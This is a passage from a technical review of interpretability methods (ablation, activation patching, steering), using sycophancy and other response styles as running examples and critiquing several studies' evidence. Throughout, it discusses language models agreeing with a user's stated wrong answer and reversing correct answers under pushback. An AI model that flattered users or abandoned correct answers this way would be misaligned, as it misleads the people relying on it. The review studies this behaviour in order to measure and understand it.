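The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. For the same head, self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and in some cases the model did better without the head. Rescaling of the stream accounted for perhaps 30% of the repair, and small groups of neurons that had been counteracting the head accounted for more. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain all self-repair, and suggested that some of it might be a side effect of putting the network into states it never reaches by itself.

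Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single mechanism. They studied four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured how 81 later units responded. The responses of 68 units changed linearly with the signal, whereas emergency backups would have stayed inactive until the signal was nearly gone. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main neurons even in the unmodified model. On this account, ablation removes a signal and the opposition it already caused, without recruiting any new units.

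This changes how a small drop should be interpreted. Suppose C adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing C then lowers the logit by only 0.3, which is also C's true net effect in normal operation. With a real backup, C produces the full effect in the intact model, but the backup replaces it after ablation and hides C's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues chose their later units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere. Their held-out tests also give stronger evidence that the response is smooth than that it is exactly linear.

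Fine-tuning may make the problem worse. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked a name-mover head and found that self-repair grew as fine-tuning on the task continued. Developers fine-tune every chat model, so a similar effect on agreement is possible, but the paper examined only one head and one task. All of this work measured the next token rather than a response style, so it is unclear how much self-repair occurs over a whole written answer.

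The measured effect of ablating one component is not a reliable upper or lower bound on its causal role. Compensation by other components can shrink the effect, while too strong an ablation or incoherent output can inflate it. *Causal Interventions*, a page of personal notes on interpretability methods, describes the effect as a lower bound on one kind of causal role, which would be right if compensation were the only distortion.

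### Removing components together

If a backup may be hiding C's role, the remedy is to remove both. Let $E$ be the fall in the style score after an ablation. The interaction between C and a suspected backup B is

$$I = E(C, B) - E(C) - E(B)$$

Suppose removing C alone lowers agreement by 5 points, removing B alone lowers it by 5, and removing both lowers it by 50. The interaction is 40 points, and testing either component alone would have missed nearly all of the 50-point drop. This happens when each component can produce the agreement without the other, as in an OR gate.

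The name movers show the same pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads changes the model's margin between the right and wrong name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Finding unknown backups by ablating every pair of heads would take many tests, since a model with 1,000 heads has almost 500,000 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead ablate each candidate head once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, then rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant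 head until the main heads are removed. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged network. The method requires knowing the main heads already, and these are unknown for most response styles.

Joint ablation can also show that the best-known components account for a small part of an effect. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing five heads that help GPT-2-large continue repeated sequences eliminated 3.6% of the benefit the model gets from repetition. Removing a community of 184 related heads eliminated all of it, even when the original five were kept. But 184 heads is about a quarter of the model's total, and a set that large is hard to describe as a component.

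*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a shortcut by which a name in the prompt sways the model's answer, and its design would suit response styles well. It ranks heads on one group of prompt templates, then removes them cumulatively on another and compares the results with those of removing random heads. Using separate templates matters because the top heads in any ranking are there partly by chance. The largest effect of any single head was 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect.

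### Sycophancy head by head

In *Gotta Catch them all*, a July 2026 preprint, Jain, Yost and Abdullah applied many of these methods to sycophancy in one model, Gemma-2-9B-it. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 950 situations involving social pressure. They then used system prompts to make Gemma play one of three agreeable characters, which they call modes of sycophancy: one who values harmony, one who flatters for approval, and one who fears conflict.

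The team ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Any change in these probabilities increases KL divergence, whether or not the answer becomes less agreeable, so these ablations do not show that any head controls agreement in written answers.

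To find heads that matter for sycophancy in particular, the paper defines a specificity ratio:

$$\text{specificity ratio} = \frac{\text{KL after zero ablation}}{\text{KL after mean ablation}}$$

A high ratio of zero-ablation KL to mean-ablation KL means that zeroing a head does far more damage than averaging it, so the average is a good replacement. The paper interprets a high ratio the opposite way, as a sign that the head carries information its average output cannot replace. Head 10 in layer 22 has a ratio of 10.8 for the harmony character and a zero-ablation KL of 0.005. Its mean-ablation KL is therefore about 0.0005, so substituting its average changed almost nothing. Head 1 in the same layer has a ratio of 0.36, so its average did nearly three times the damage that zeroing did, yet the paper classes it as a general head whose average can replace it. The ratio also involves no control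 behavior, unlike specificity in the usual sense.

Head 7 in layer 30 has the highest ratios, 13 to 23. The team had also described every head by six measurements, mostly of where its attention went and how concentrated it was, and this head was not unusual on any of them. A head in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other when the model played a character, but removing it barely affected the output. Both cases are good evidence that attention patterns are a poor guide to causal influence. But the claim that head 7 is the most sycophancy-specific head depends on the ratio. Other evidence for the claim is narrower. Zeroing the head disturbed the harmony character 2.34 times as much as it disturbed the other two on average, but all three characters are agreeable, so the comparison provides little evidence about hedging, length or accuracy.

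Removing the top ten heads together produced between 1.6% and 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a full layer, depending on the character. Jain and colleagues conclude that the computation is widely distributed. That may be true, but zeroing a layer disrupts much more than sycophancy, so these percentages don't measure the ten heads' share of sycophancy. The same limitation applies to the directional ablations, where projecting 32 directions out of layer 22 produced at most 6.3% of the full-layer effect, after a correction for random directions. By contrast, adding eight directions to a neutral run in layer 18 recovered 98% of the shift toward the flattering character. Adding a direction can evidently produce a style that the model doesn't need that direction to maintain.

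The joint ablations also need careful interpretation. The paper labels a pair of heads redundant when removing both has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. But when one head backs up another, removing both has more effect than that sum, as with the name movers. Removing heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 together gave a KL of 0.004, while removing head 11 alone gave 0.011, which looks more like two effects that partly cancel. The paper also calls a pair synergistic because its joint KL was 1.74 times the sum of the separate KLs. For small changes, though, KL grows with the square of the shift in the logits. Two heads that shift the logits equally and in the same direction will therefore together give four times the KL of one, or twice the sum, even if they don't interact.

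The study therefore supports a statement such as "zeroing this head changes Gemma's next token more when it plays one agreeable character than when it plays the others". Calling the head "the sycophancy head" would require agreement scores from written answers, as well as joint ablations to show how much of the style other heads maintain.

Some behaviors are concentrated enough in one head to support a claim about that head. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with common knowledge. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the effect of removing the whole group of relevant heads. In Qwen-VL 7B, by contrast, the group had 21 heads, and for 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 were removed, removing any one of them alone did not change the answer.

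## Activation patching: swapping activations between prompts

Ablation replaces a component's output with a generic value, such as zero or an average. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's output on a different prompt. If the two prompts differ only in whether the user states a view, the swap changes the information the component carries about that view and leaves the rest of its output roughly unchanged.

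### One swap on a minimal pair

In the running example, the plain prompt contains only the question about helium, and the view prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)". To patch an attention head, an experimenter takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the plain prompt and store the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on the view prompt and record the margin Δ between the correct letter and the user's letter.
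3. Run the view prompt again with the stored output in place of the head's own, and let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the margin has moved back toward its plain value.

Dividing that movement by the full gap between the plain and view margins gives the recovered share, which is the mediation ratio from the first section.

Suppose the margin is 4 on the plain prompt, −2 on the view prompt and 1 after the swap. The recovered share is 3/6, or 0.5. The correct letter now scores higher, although half of the view's effect remains.

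The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that handle the language. A head that helps keep the text grammatical has nearly the same output on both landmark prompts, so swapping that output changes little, even though ablating the head could ruin the answer.

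### Total, direct and indirect effects

The recovered share has an exact meaning in causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Let $\Delta(v, c)$ be the margin when the prompt has setting $v$ and component C has the activity it would have under setting $c$, with 1 for a stated view and 0 for none. Ordinary runs give $\Delta(0,0)$ and $\Delta(1,1)$, and the swap above gives $\Delta(1,0)$. Then

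$$\text{total effect} = \Delta(0,0) - \Delta(1,1)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \Delta(1,0) - \Delta(1,1)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \Delta(0,0) - \Delta(1,0)$$

The direct effect includes every route that bypasses C, even if the route passes through other components. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, so the recovered share is the indirect effect divided by the total. In the example, the total effect of 6 consists of an indirect effect of 3 through C and a direct effect of 3 around it.

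Patching is the most direct test of the mediation link, because the swap has an effect only if both the view changes C and that particular change alters the answer. A probe tests whether C's activity correlates with the view or the style, and ablation tests whether C influences the answer.

The effect measured by swapping C's activation also includes the effect of everything earlier components passed to C. Path patching can separate the steps by letting the swapped activation reach only one chosen later component. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this can distinguish a head that acts on the answer through a second head from one that acts directly while the second head amplifies or dampens the first head's signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

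### Removing a signal and inserting it

The reverse experiment copies C's activity from the view run into the plain run. Its score is the share of the view's effect that the swap reproduces:

$$R_{\text{insert}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{view}}}$$

Removal tests whether the model needs C's signal to agree, and insertion tests whether that signal is enough. Researchers usually call the two directions noising and denoising. Noising copies activations from a "corrupted" run into a "clean" one, and denoising does the opposite. But a researcher studying agreement may call the view run clean because it shows the behavior, while one studying accuracy would call the plain run clean. The same swap then gets opposite names, so stating which run each activation came from is safer.

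The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose heads A and B both respond to the stated view. If they form an OR gate, either head's signal alone lowers the margin from 4 to −2, whereas an AND gate requires both signals.

| Swap | OR gate: margin | OR gate: share | AND gate: margin | AND gate: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's signal from the view run | −2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Remove both signals | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
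| Insert A's signal into the plain run | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Insert both signals | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Removing signals one at a time would miss both heads under the OR gate, and inserting them one at a time would miss both under the AND gate. If the heads' effects added together, with each head lowering the margin by 3, swapping either head alone, in either direction, would give a score of 0.5. A gap between a component's two scores therefore means that its effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

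Backup heads behave like an OR gate. AND gates arise where one component depends on another, as in a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Removing the output of either breaks the completion. Inserting the head's output into a run on unrelated words does nothing, because "Peace" is missing, but inserting the neuron's output alone restores "Prize". Late components often pass insertion tests because their activity already includes the results of earlier steps.

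### When a stated view takes effect

*When Truth Is Overridden* shows how much the choice of layer matters when swapping activations. The paper first read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct layer by layer with the logit lens, which treats each layer as if it were the last. This placed the shift toward the user's answer at around layers 16 to 19, but that evidence is only observational. For the intervention, the paper chose the layer where the lens predictions for plain and view prompts differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Copying the plain state into the view run reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%.

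Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, followed only by a normalization and the unembedding. Swapping the whole state there at the answer position therefore swaps the answers, however the model arrived at them, and would do so for any two prompts with different answers. If Llama's agreement rate is 46.6%, the lowest the paper reports for its seven models, the inserted states may simply have reproduced the answers of the view run. The swap thus gives little support to the paper's conclusion that late-layer representations cause sycophancy, and it does not test whether anything decisive happens at layers 16 to 19.

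A second claim in the paper, that models do not encode the user's expertise, also rests on observation. The paper uses it to explain why the models agreed at almost the same rate whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, with differences of at most 4.4 percentage points. Its evidence is that activations for the three levels of expertise overlap when projected onto their main axes of variation, but a probe could still easily find a difference that is not visible on those axes.

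Chen and colleagues patched the same Llama model at every layer, copying the last token's residual stream from the plain run into two other runs. In the run with swapped option labels and no stated view, the recovered share stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. In the view run, it began rising around layer 12. The user's view therefore affects the last position several layers before the logit lens can detect it, since the lens shows only information that already favors a particular output token.

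Patching individual heads then identified the early heads described in the first section. Before layer 17, a head's effects in the two runs were only weakly related (correlation 0.26). To test whether these heads depended on answer letters, the team repeated the experiment on free-form trivia questions, scoring the first token of the correct answer against the first token of the user's wrong one. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same in both experiments. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

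When the user only asks "Are you sure?", swapping certain heads' outputs back to their earlier values restores the original answer, so those heads contribute to the reversal. The more specific claim that they *suppress* the correct answer also relies on evidence from probes that several of them encode that answer after the pushback. But a head could encode the correct answer without suppressing it.

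### Influence without mediation

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied which number a model gives when a user asks for one within a range. Unlike agreement, this choice has no right answer to measure against. They found a neuron in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B with a large influence on the choice. On newly worded requests for a number from 1 to 40, setting the neuron to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%.

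They also tested whether this neuron carries the effect of the prompt. They gave it the value it takes under a different instruction and measured how far the distribution of answers moved toward the one that instruction produces:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{JS}(\text{patched}_j, \text{donor}_j)}{\sum_j \text{JS}(\text{recipient}_j, \text{donor}_j)}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The donor prompt supplies the value, the recipient prompt receives it, and the sums run over all pairs. $F$ is the recovered share computed over a whole distribution instead of one margin. For ordinary requests paired with requests for a uniform choice, $F$ was 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in three related Qwen models. In a separate comparison, replacing the whole residual stream at layer 29 gave 0.42 and 0.35 in two of the models, while replacing only the neuron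 gave −0.06 and −0.04.

The neuron can thus redirect the choice, but on average it carries almost none of the effect of these instructions. Still, 7 to 13% of the single-neuron swaps shifted the distribution noticeably, some toward the donor and some away from it.

In a second experiment, the researchers traced an edit's effect from one token to the next. On one prompt, they raised the neuron's activity just before the answer, which changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both answers start with the digit 1, and the researchers had removed the edit by the time the model processed that digit. The edit must therefore have affected the second digit through the cache, where attention heads keep a key vector and a value vector for each earlier position. The key helps set the attention weight, and the value enters the weighted average.

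Huang and Liu exchanged parts of this cache between the edited and unedited runs. The edit had lowered the margin between 7 and 5 as the second digit from 0.390 to −0.030. Inserting the edited cache entries from layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered the margin to 0.104, and the reverse swap raised it from −0.030 to 0.257. Each swap accounted for about 68% of the edit's effect, but only the second changed the answer, because the edited run was much closer to a tie. Counting changed answers would therefore have hidden that the two effects were nearly equal. Exchanging all the affected entries reproduced the other run exactly, but the architecture guarantees this result, so it only confirms that the code works.

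A head's recovered share also depends partly on how later components process its output. In one test, the researchers swapped either the output of a single head in layer 33 or the outputs of the other 31 heads. The immediate contributions to the margin were almost the same, at 0.022 for the single head and 0.023 for the others, but the final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. Holding the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed nearly eliminated this difference.

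The interventions support a detailed account of one case, but that case is unusual. The researchers picked the prompt because it was the only one where an edit in their panel changed the most likely answer. The margin between 17 and 15 on that prompt was 0.39, while the median margin over eighteen prompts was 19.8. On another wording, a slightly stronger edit only reduced the margin between 7 and 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, and the model still answered 17.

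### Counting down to the end of a sentence

Length is closer to what people usually mean by a response style. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set length and final word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They paired prompts that differed only in the length requested, ran the one with the longer target, and stopped the sentence just before the shorter one would end. Then, one layer at a time, they copied in the residual stream at the token "-word" from the prompt with the shorter target and checked whether the model now favored the final word.

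The swap strongly raised that word's logit when made between about layer 4 and layer 18, but had almost no effect in later layers. This shows that the state at "-word" carries the requested length and that this information has reached later positions by layer 18.

The researchers looked for the heads that read the "-word" token by measuring how much each head in layer 18 transfers from it to later positions. Three heads stood out, and the researchers call them countdown heads because their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. The researchers observed these heads but did not patch or ablate them, so the evidence that the model uses them to end the sentence is indirect. Removing them and checking whether sentences still end at the target length would be a direct test.

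The evidence for the study's broader claims is also part causal and part correlational. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, replacing the activations at their closing marks with those from another prompt changed the predicted length of a third string to match that other prompt. This is causal evidence about length the model infers for itself. The claims that the same mechanism operates in haikus, tweets and tables, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar one, rest on probe readings and on similarities in the geometry of activations. All of these tasks have a fixed or strongly implied length, so they provide little evidence about why a model writes six paragraphs when nobody specified a length.

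### Limits of the swap

A recovered share reflects every difference between the two prompts. The view prompt is longer than the plain one, mentions the letter B one more time and uses the first person. A head that responds to any of these differences could produce a high score. The label-swap run rules out heads that merely output a new letter, but it can't rule out heads that respond to an added sentence, because it doesn't contain one.

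The margin can also mislead. In the view run, the model strongly favors the user's letter, so almost any damage will narrow the gap between the options and look like recovery, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. If a patch left the model with no preference, the margin would rise from −2 to 0 and the recovered share would be 0.33, although the patch had restored nothing. Inspecting the two logits separately helps reveal this. Probabilities have a different problem, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point.

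Activation patching is even harder with long answers because once the outputs of two runs differ, their token positions no longer correspond, and there is no obvious state to copy. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only pairs whose sentences began with the same words, and Chen and colleagues avoided it by scoring only the first token. Neither method measures whether a component keeps an answer agreeable over several paragraphs.

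Patching has an advantage over zero ablation because the component really produced each patched value. But no prompt may produce the resulting combination, in which one head reflects a conversation that contains no view while every other head reflects one that does. According to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, patching can create activations outside the normal range. Inserting any activation from another prompt may therefore cause part of the measured effect.

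### Patching a single direction

Experimenters can also patch one direction instead of a whole component. If $h$ is the component's activation, $v$ a unit vector and $p$ the projection of $h$ on $v$, inserting the view along $v$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{plain}} + (p_{\text{view}} - p_{\text{plain}})\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace of a component can change the model's output even when the model doesn't use that component for the task. Consider a component with two entries. The first is 2 when the user states a view and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. Raising the second would make the model agree, but it is 0 in both runs. The component therefore plays no part in the agreement, and swapping all of it changes nothing.

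Patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the plain state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the projection onto $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$ with the view and 0 without it. The second entry is now 1, so the model agrees. The direction correlates with the view only through the first entry, which has no effect on the output. It influences the output through the second entry, which the view never changes. The paper calls the first part disconnected and the second dormant.

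MLPs can have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. The risk is greatest when researchers find the direction by distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to train a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. Makelov and colleagues studied the task of completing a sentence with the right name and found such a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem and found a direction there for the same information that held up in further tests.

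In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection is plausible for MLPs. When most dimensions don't affect an MLP's output, almost any direction that tracks a cue will have some part with no effect, even if the model uses that direction. But the reply doesn't remove the concern raised by the toy example, and Wu and colleagues credit the earlier paper's examples with advancing the field.

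If patching along a direction changes the answer but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction is suspect. This check isn't conclusive, because two real signals that normally cancel would give the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it could explain directions of this kind in so many MLP layers.

### Recovering a known pathway

For most models, nobody knows the true pathway, so researchers can't check directly whether patching has found it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one model to complete names through a known set of connections and included it in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods. They scored each method by AUROC, which here measures how well the method ranked the real connections above the others.

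| Method | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, on activations | Estimates the effects of swaps from gradients, in several steps | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | Trains a filter that keeps as few connections as possible | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | Estimates the effects of all swaps from gradients at once | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | Compares vectors without intervening | 0.71 |
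| Random scores | Ignores the model | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | Swaps each connection separately | 0.28 |

Exact patching did worst, although the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it runs slowly, which forced them to use fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss how they act together. Too few examples would normally pull a score toward 0.5, so something more systematic probably contributed to its score of 0.28. In GPT-2 small, exact patching was the best method on the same task, judged by how well the selected connections reproduced the model's behavior.

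This result comes from one trained model and one task, and no task in the benchmark concerns response style. The method with the best average results across the benchmark, another version of integrated gradients, scored 0.71 on the known pathway, no better than the method that doesn't intervene. A method that is good at reproducing a model's behavior evidently isn't always good at finding the model's actual connections.

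The benchmark's other half tested methods for finding directions that carry a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search generally did best. Sparse autoencoders are trained to split activations into many separate features, but those features did no better than ordinary neurons. On most tasks, the score was the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer. The kind of direction Makelov and colleagues describe could also score well on this measure, although most of the tests used the residual stream, where they expect the problem to be less common.

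## Steering in both directions and dose-response tests

Activation patching can insert only values that a component produced on another prompt, whereas steering lets an experimenter add a direction to the activations in any amount and with either sign. The experimenter then measures how the style changes. If adding the direction makes the model agree more and subtracting it makes the model agree less, the direction appears to control agreement. In 2024, researchers reported that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse requests, and studies have since looked for directions that control other behaviors.

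### The intervention and its dose

Steering changes the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer and lets the later layers run as usual:

$$h \to h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, which is negative when the experimenter subtracts the direction. The experimenter also chooses which token positions to steer, such as the last one in the prompt or every position.

The most common $v$ is the difference of means from the section on probes, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ is the average state with the style and $\mu_-$ is the average without it. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) computed an analogy direction this way from 600 everyday concepts. Xu prompted the model to explain each concept once with an analogy and once literally, and read the states at the last token of each prompt.

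A value of $\alpha$ means little until the length of $v$ is known. If $v$ is the raw difference of means, $\alpha = 1$ moves the state by the average distance between the two groups, or one natural gap. If the experimenter first rescales $v$ to a unit vector $\hat v$, the dose in natural gaps is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\alpha}{g}, \qquad g = \hat v \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Suppose the projection on $\hat v$ averages 6 when the model agrees and 2 when it doesn't, so the gap $g$ is 4. Setting $\alpha$ to 4 then moves the projection of a typical disagreeing state from 2 to 6, the agreeing average. Setting $\alpha$ to 20, a dose of five gaps, moves it from 2 to 22. If projections within each group have a standard deviation of 1, no real conversation comes near 22, and the experiment tests the model in a state it never reaches without steering.

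Some researchers instead measure the dose relative to the length of the whole activation. If that length is 100 in the same example, a vector 5% as long is 1.25 gaps, and a vector of equal length is 25 gaps. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, using vectors up to a quarter as long as the average activation. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) steered along a direction for whether a user wants praise or criticism, using vectors up to the full length of the activation and longer.

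A steering dose that looks small can also be large relative to the activations it changes. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, added a unit vector at strengths of about 2 to 2.6 to make Llama models describe their own processing. In the 70-billion-parameter model, activations at the steered layer reached a length of only about 3 in one set of ordinary descriptive texts, so the added vector was almost as long as the activations themselves.

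### Why almost any direction works both ways

Let $S(h)$ be the style score, such as the probability that the model agrees. For small $\alpha$,

$$S(h + \alpha v) \approx S(h) + \alpha\, \nabla S \cdot v = S(h) + \alpha\, \lVert \nabla S \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

The gradient $\nabla S$ is the vector along which the score rises fastest, and $\theta$ is the angle between it and $v$. Unless the two are orthogonal, the last term is nonzero and changes sign with $\alpha$. At small doses, adding and subtracting nearly any direction therefore have opposite effects on the style. Once an experimenter has measured the effect of a small addition, the opposite effect of a small subtraction adds almost no evidence about what the direction means.

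A confound can pass the two-way test for this reason. Suppose the model decides whether to agree by reading a unit direction $u$, so that the gradient lies along $u$. In the examples that the researcher collected, users who got agreement also wrote longer messages. The researcher ends up with a different unit direction, $c$, which mostly tracks message length and has a cosine of 0.3 with $u$:

$$c = 0.3\,u + 0.95\,w$$

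Here $w$ is orthogonal to $u$ and carries the length of the message, which no later layer uses. If one unit along $u$ raises agreement by 20 points, the linear approximation gives these changes:

| Dose | Along $u$ | Along $c$ | Along a random direction with cosine 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −40 | −12 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −20 | −6 | −0.4 |
| +1 | +20 | +6 | +0.4 |
| +2 | +40 | +12 | +0.8 |

The whole effect of steering along $c$ comes from the part of $c$ that lies along $u$, and steering along $w$ alone would do nothing. The results for $c$ still form a clean, symmetric dose-response curve with 30% of the true slope, so a researcher who tested only $c$ might wrongly conclude that the model uses message length to decide whether to agree. Raising the dose hides the difference in slope, since 3.3 units along $c$ have about the same effect as one unit along $u$.

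Two directions can have a cosine above 0.3 without any shared meaning. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) compared difference-of-means directions for two ways of changing an answer and found a cosine of 0.785. Shuffling the labels gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9 because the entries of a hidden state are strongly correlated, so Lee withdrew the measurement.

A steering result is more informative if the dose-response slope is much steeper than the slopes for control directions of the same length, if it holds across the doses that occur in real prompts, if the text stays coherent, and if related behaviors don't change.

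### Comparing the slope with controls

In Cho and colleagues' main experiment, steering shifted the error rate in both directions, as researchers hope it will. They trained a logistic regression on activations from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using 200 questions that target common misconceptions. While the model answered 617 other questions, they added or subtracted the learned direction at layer 20, at every token position. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the strongest subtraction and 52% at the strongest addition. The difference between the two extremes was 9.1 percentage points before rounding, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction orthogonal to the learned one.

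Splitting such a curve into two parts makes it easier to read:

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(-\alpha)}{2}$$

$$\text{shared part} = \frac{S(\alpha) + S(-\alpha)}{2} - S(0)$$

The directional part of the effect reverses when the sign of the dose reverses. The shared part is the same under addition and subtraction, as the effect of general damage tends to be. In this experiment, the directional part was about 4.5 points and the shared part about half a point, so damage explains little of the result.

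The replications are less convincing than the summary of them suggests. Cho and colleagues ran the test on five more models and subtracted the orthogonal direction's effect from the learned direction's effect. The difference was at least 4.1 points in every model. In Gemma-2-2B it was 7.3 points, but most of that came from the orthogonal control, which moved the error rate by 4.5 points, while the learned direction moved it by 2.8 points the other way. The paper gives one value for each kind of control, so we can't tell how often an arbitrary direction would match the learned one.

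The experiment also measured correctness rather than response style, although style may have affected the score. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with a list of correct answers than with a list of incorrect ones. The same team found that, in GPT-2, the internal features most associated with incorrect answers included some related to hedging language. A direction that changed only how the model hedges might therefore change the measured error rate.

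Kwon compared a learned direction with many random ones. In each test message, a user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. An opening clause indicates whether the user wants appreciation or criticism, and the rest of the message is the same in both versions. When users wanted appreciation, Qwen2.5-3B withheld unrequested feedback in 65% of 60 cases. Adding the direction at layer 30 raised this rate to 82% when the added vector was half as long as the average activation, and to 98% when it was equally long. At one and a half times the average length, the text lost coherence. In a smaller blind comparison, judged by the majority vote of three human raters, the rate rose from 71% to 100%.

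Kwon steered replies to 24 messages toward criticism and toward appreciation, using a learned direction and, as controls, 48 random directions of the same length. With the learned direction, the model offered feedback on 17 messages when steered toward criticism and on 3 when steered toward appreciation, a difference of 14. The best random direction produced a difference of 13. In a second model, the difference was 16 for the learned direction and 15 for the best random one. The learned direction beat every control, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but the best random directions worked almost as well for steering both ways.

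Under the linear approximation, a random direction should have a tiny slope, because in a space with thousands of dimensions its cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.02. For random directions to come so close to the learned direction's effect, either the learned direction is also poorly aligned with the gradient or the dose was far outside the linear range. The second explanation seems likely, since the text became incoherent at a dose only 50% higher.

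The effect also faded as replies grew longer. When the reply limit was raised from about 45 tokens to 100, the difference in Qwen2.5-3B fell from 14 to 4, while a random direction reached 12. The steered model started by congratulating the user, then drifted back to giving feedback. Kwon also tested a different intent, whether a user wants support or solutions, and reports a null result, with differences of 6 and 11 in two models against 19 and 16 for the best random directions.

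### The natural range

If $v$ captures most of the difference between the two styles, adding it to a plain prompt at a dose of one natural gap should have roughly the same effect as asking for the style in words.

Xu's experiment comes close to this for analogies. A judge model rated how well answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT used analogies, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.74 for literal prompts, 4.38 when the prompt asked for an analogy, and 3.53 when Xu added one natural gap to literal prompts. Steering produced 48% of the increase that asking did. Fifteen human raters, scoring a smaller sample from three models, gave 1.32, 3.80 and 3.16, or 74%. Random vectors of the same length left the overall quality score at about its baseline of 3.22 at every strength up to 2.

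Two details of the design complicate the comparison. Xu measured the gap only at the last token of the prompt but added it at every position, so the total intervention was larger than the difference a real prompt produces. Xu also removed from the vector a small part linked to single words.

The evidence for subtraction is weaker. According to the main text, subtracting the vector lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that naturally invite analogies. An appendix instead describes subtracting it on literal prompts, which leave few analogies to remove, and reports that the count of words such as "like" and "imagine" fell from one or two to zero. Xu reports no fluency score for the subtraction, so the text may also have become worse overall.

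Gemma's quality peaked at one gap ($\alpha = 1$) and collapsed from 1.5 onward, while Qwen-2.5 models were still improving at 2. Xu attributes the difference to the shape of the surrounding activation space, and specifically to how much instruction data each model was trained on. A simpler possibility is that one natural gap is a larger share of the activation's length in Gemma than in Qwen-2.5. Plotting quality against that share for each model would help separate the explanations.

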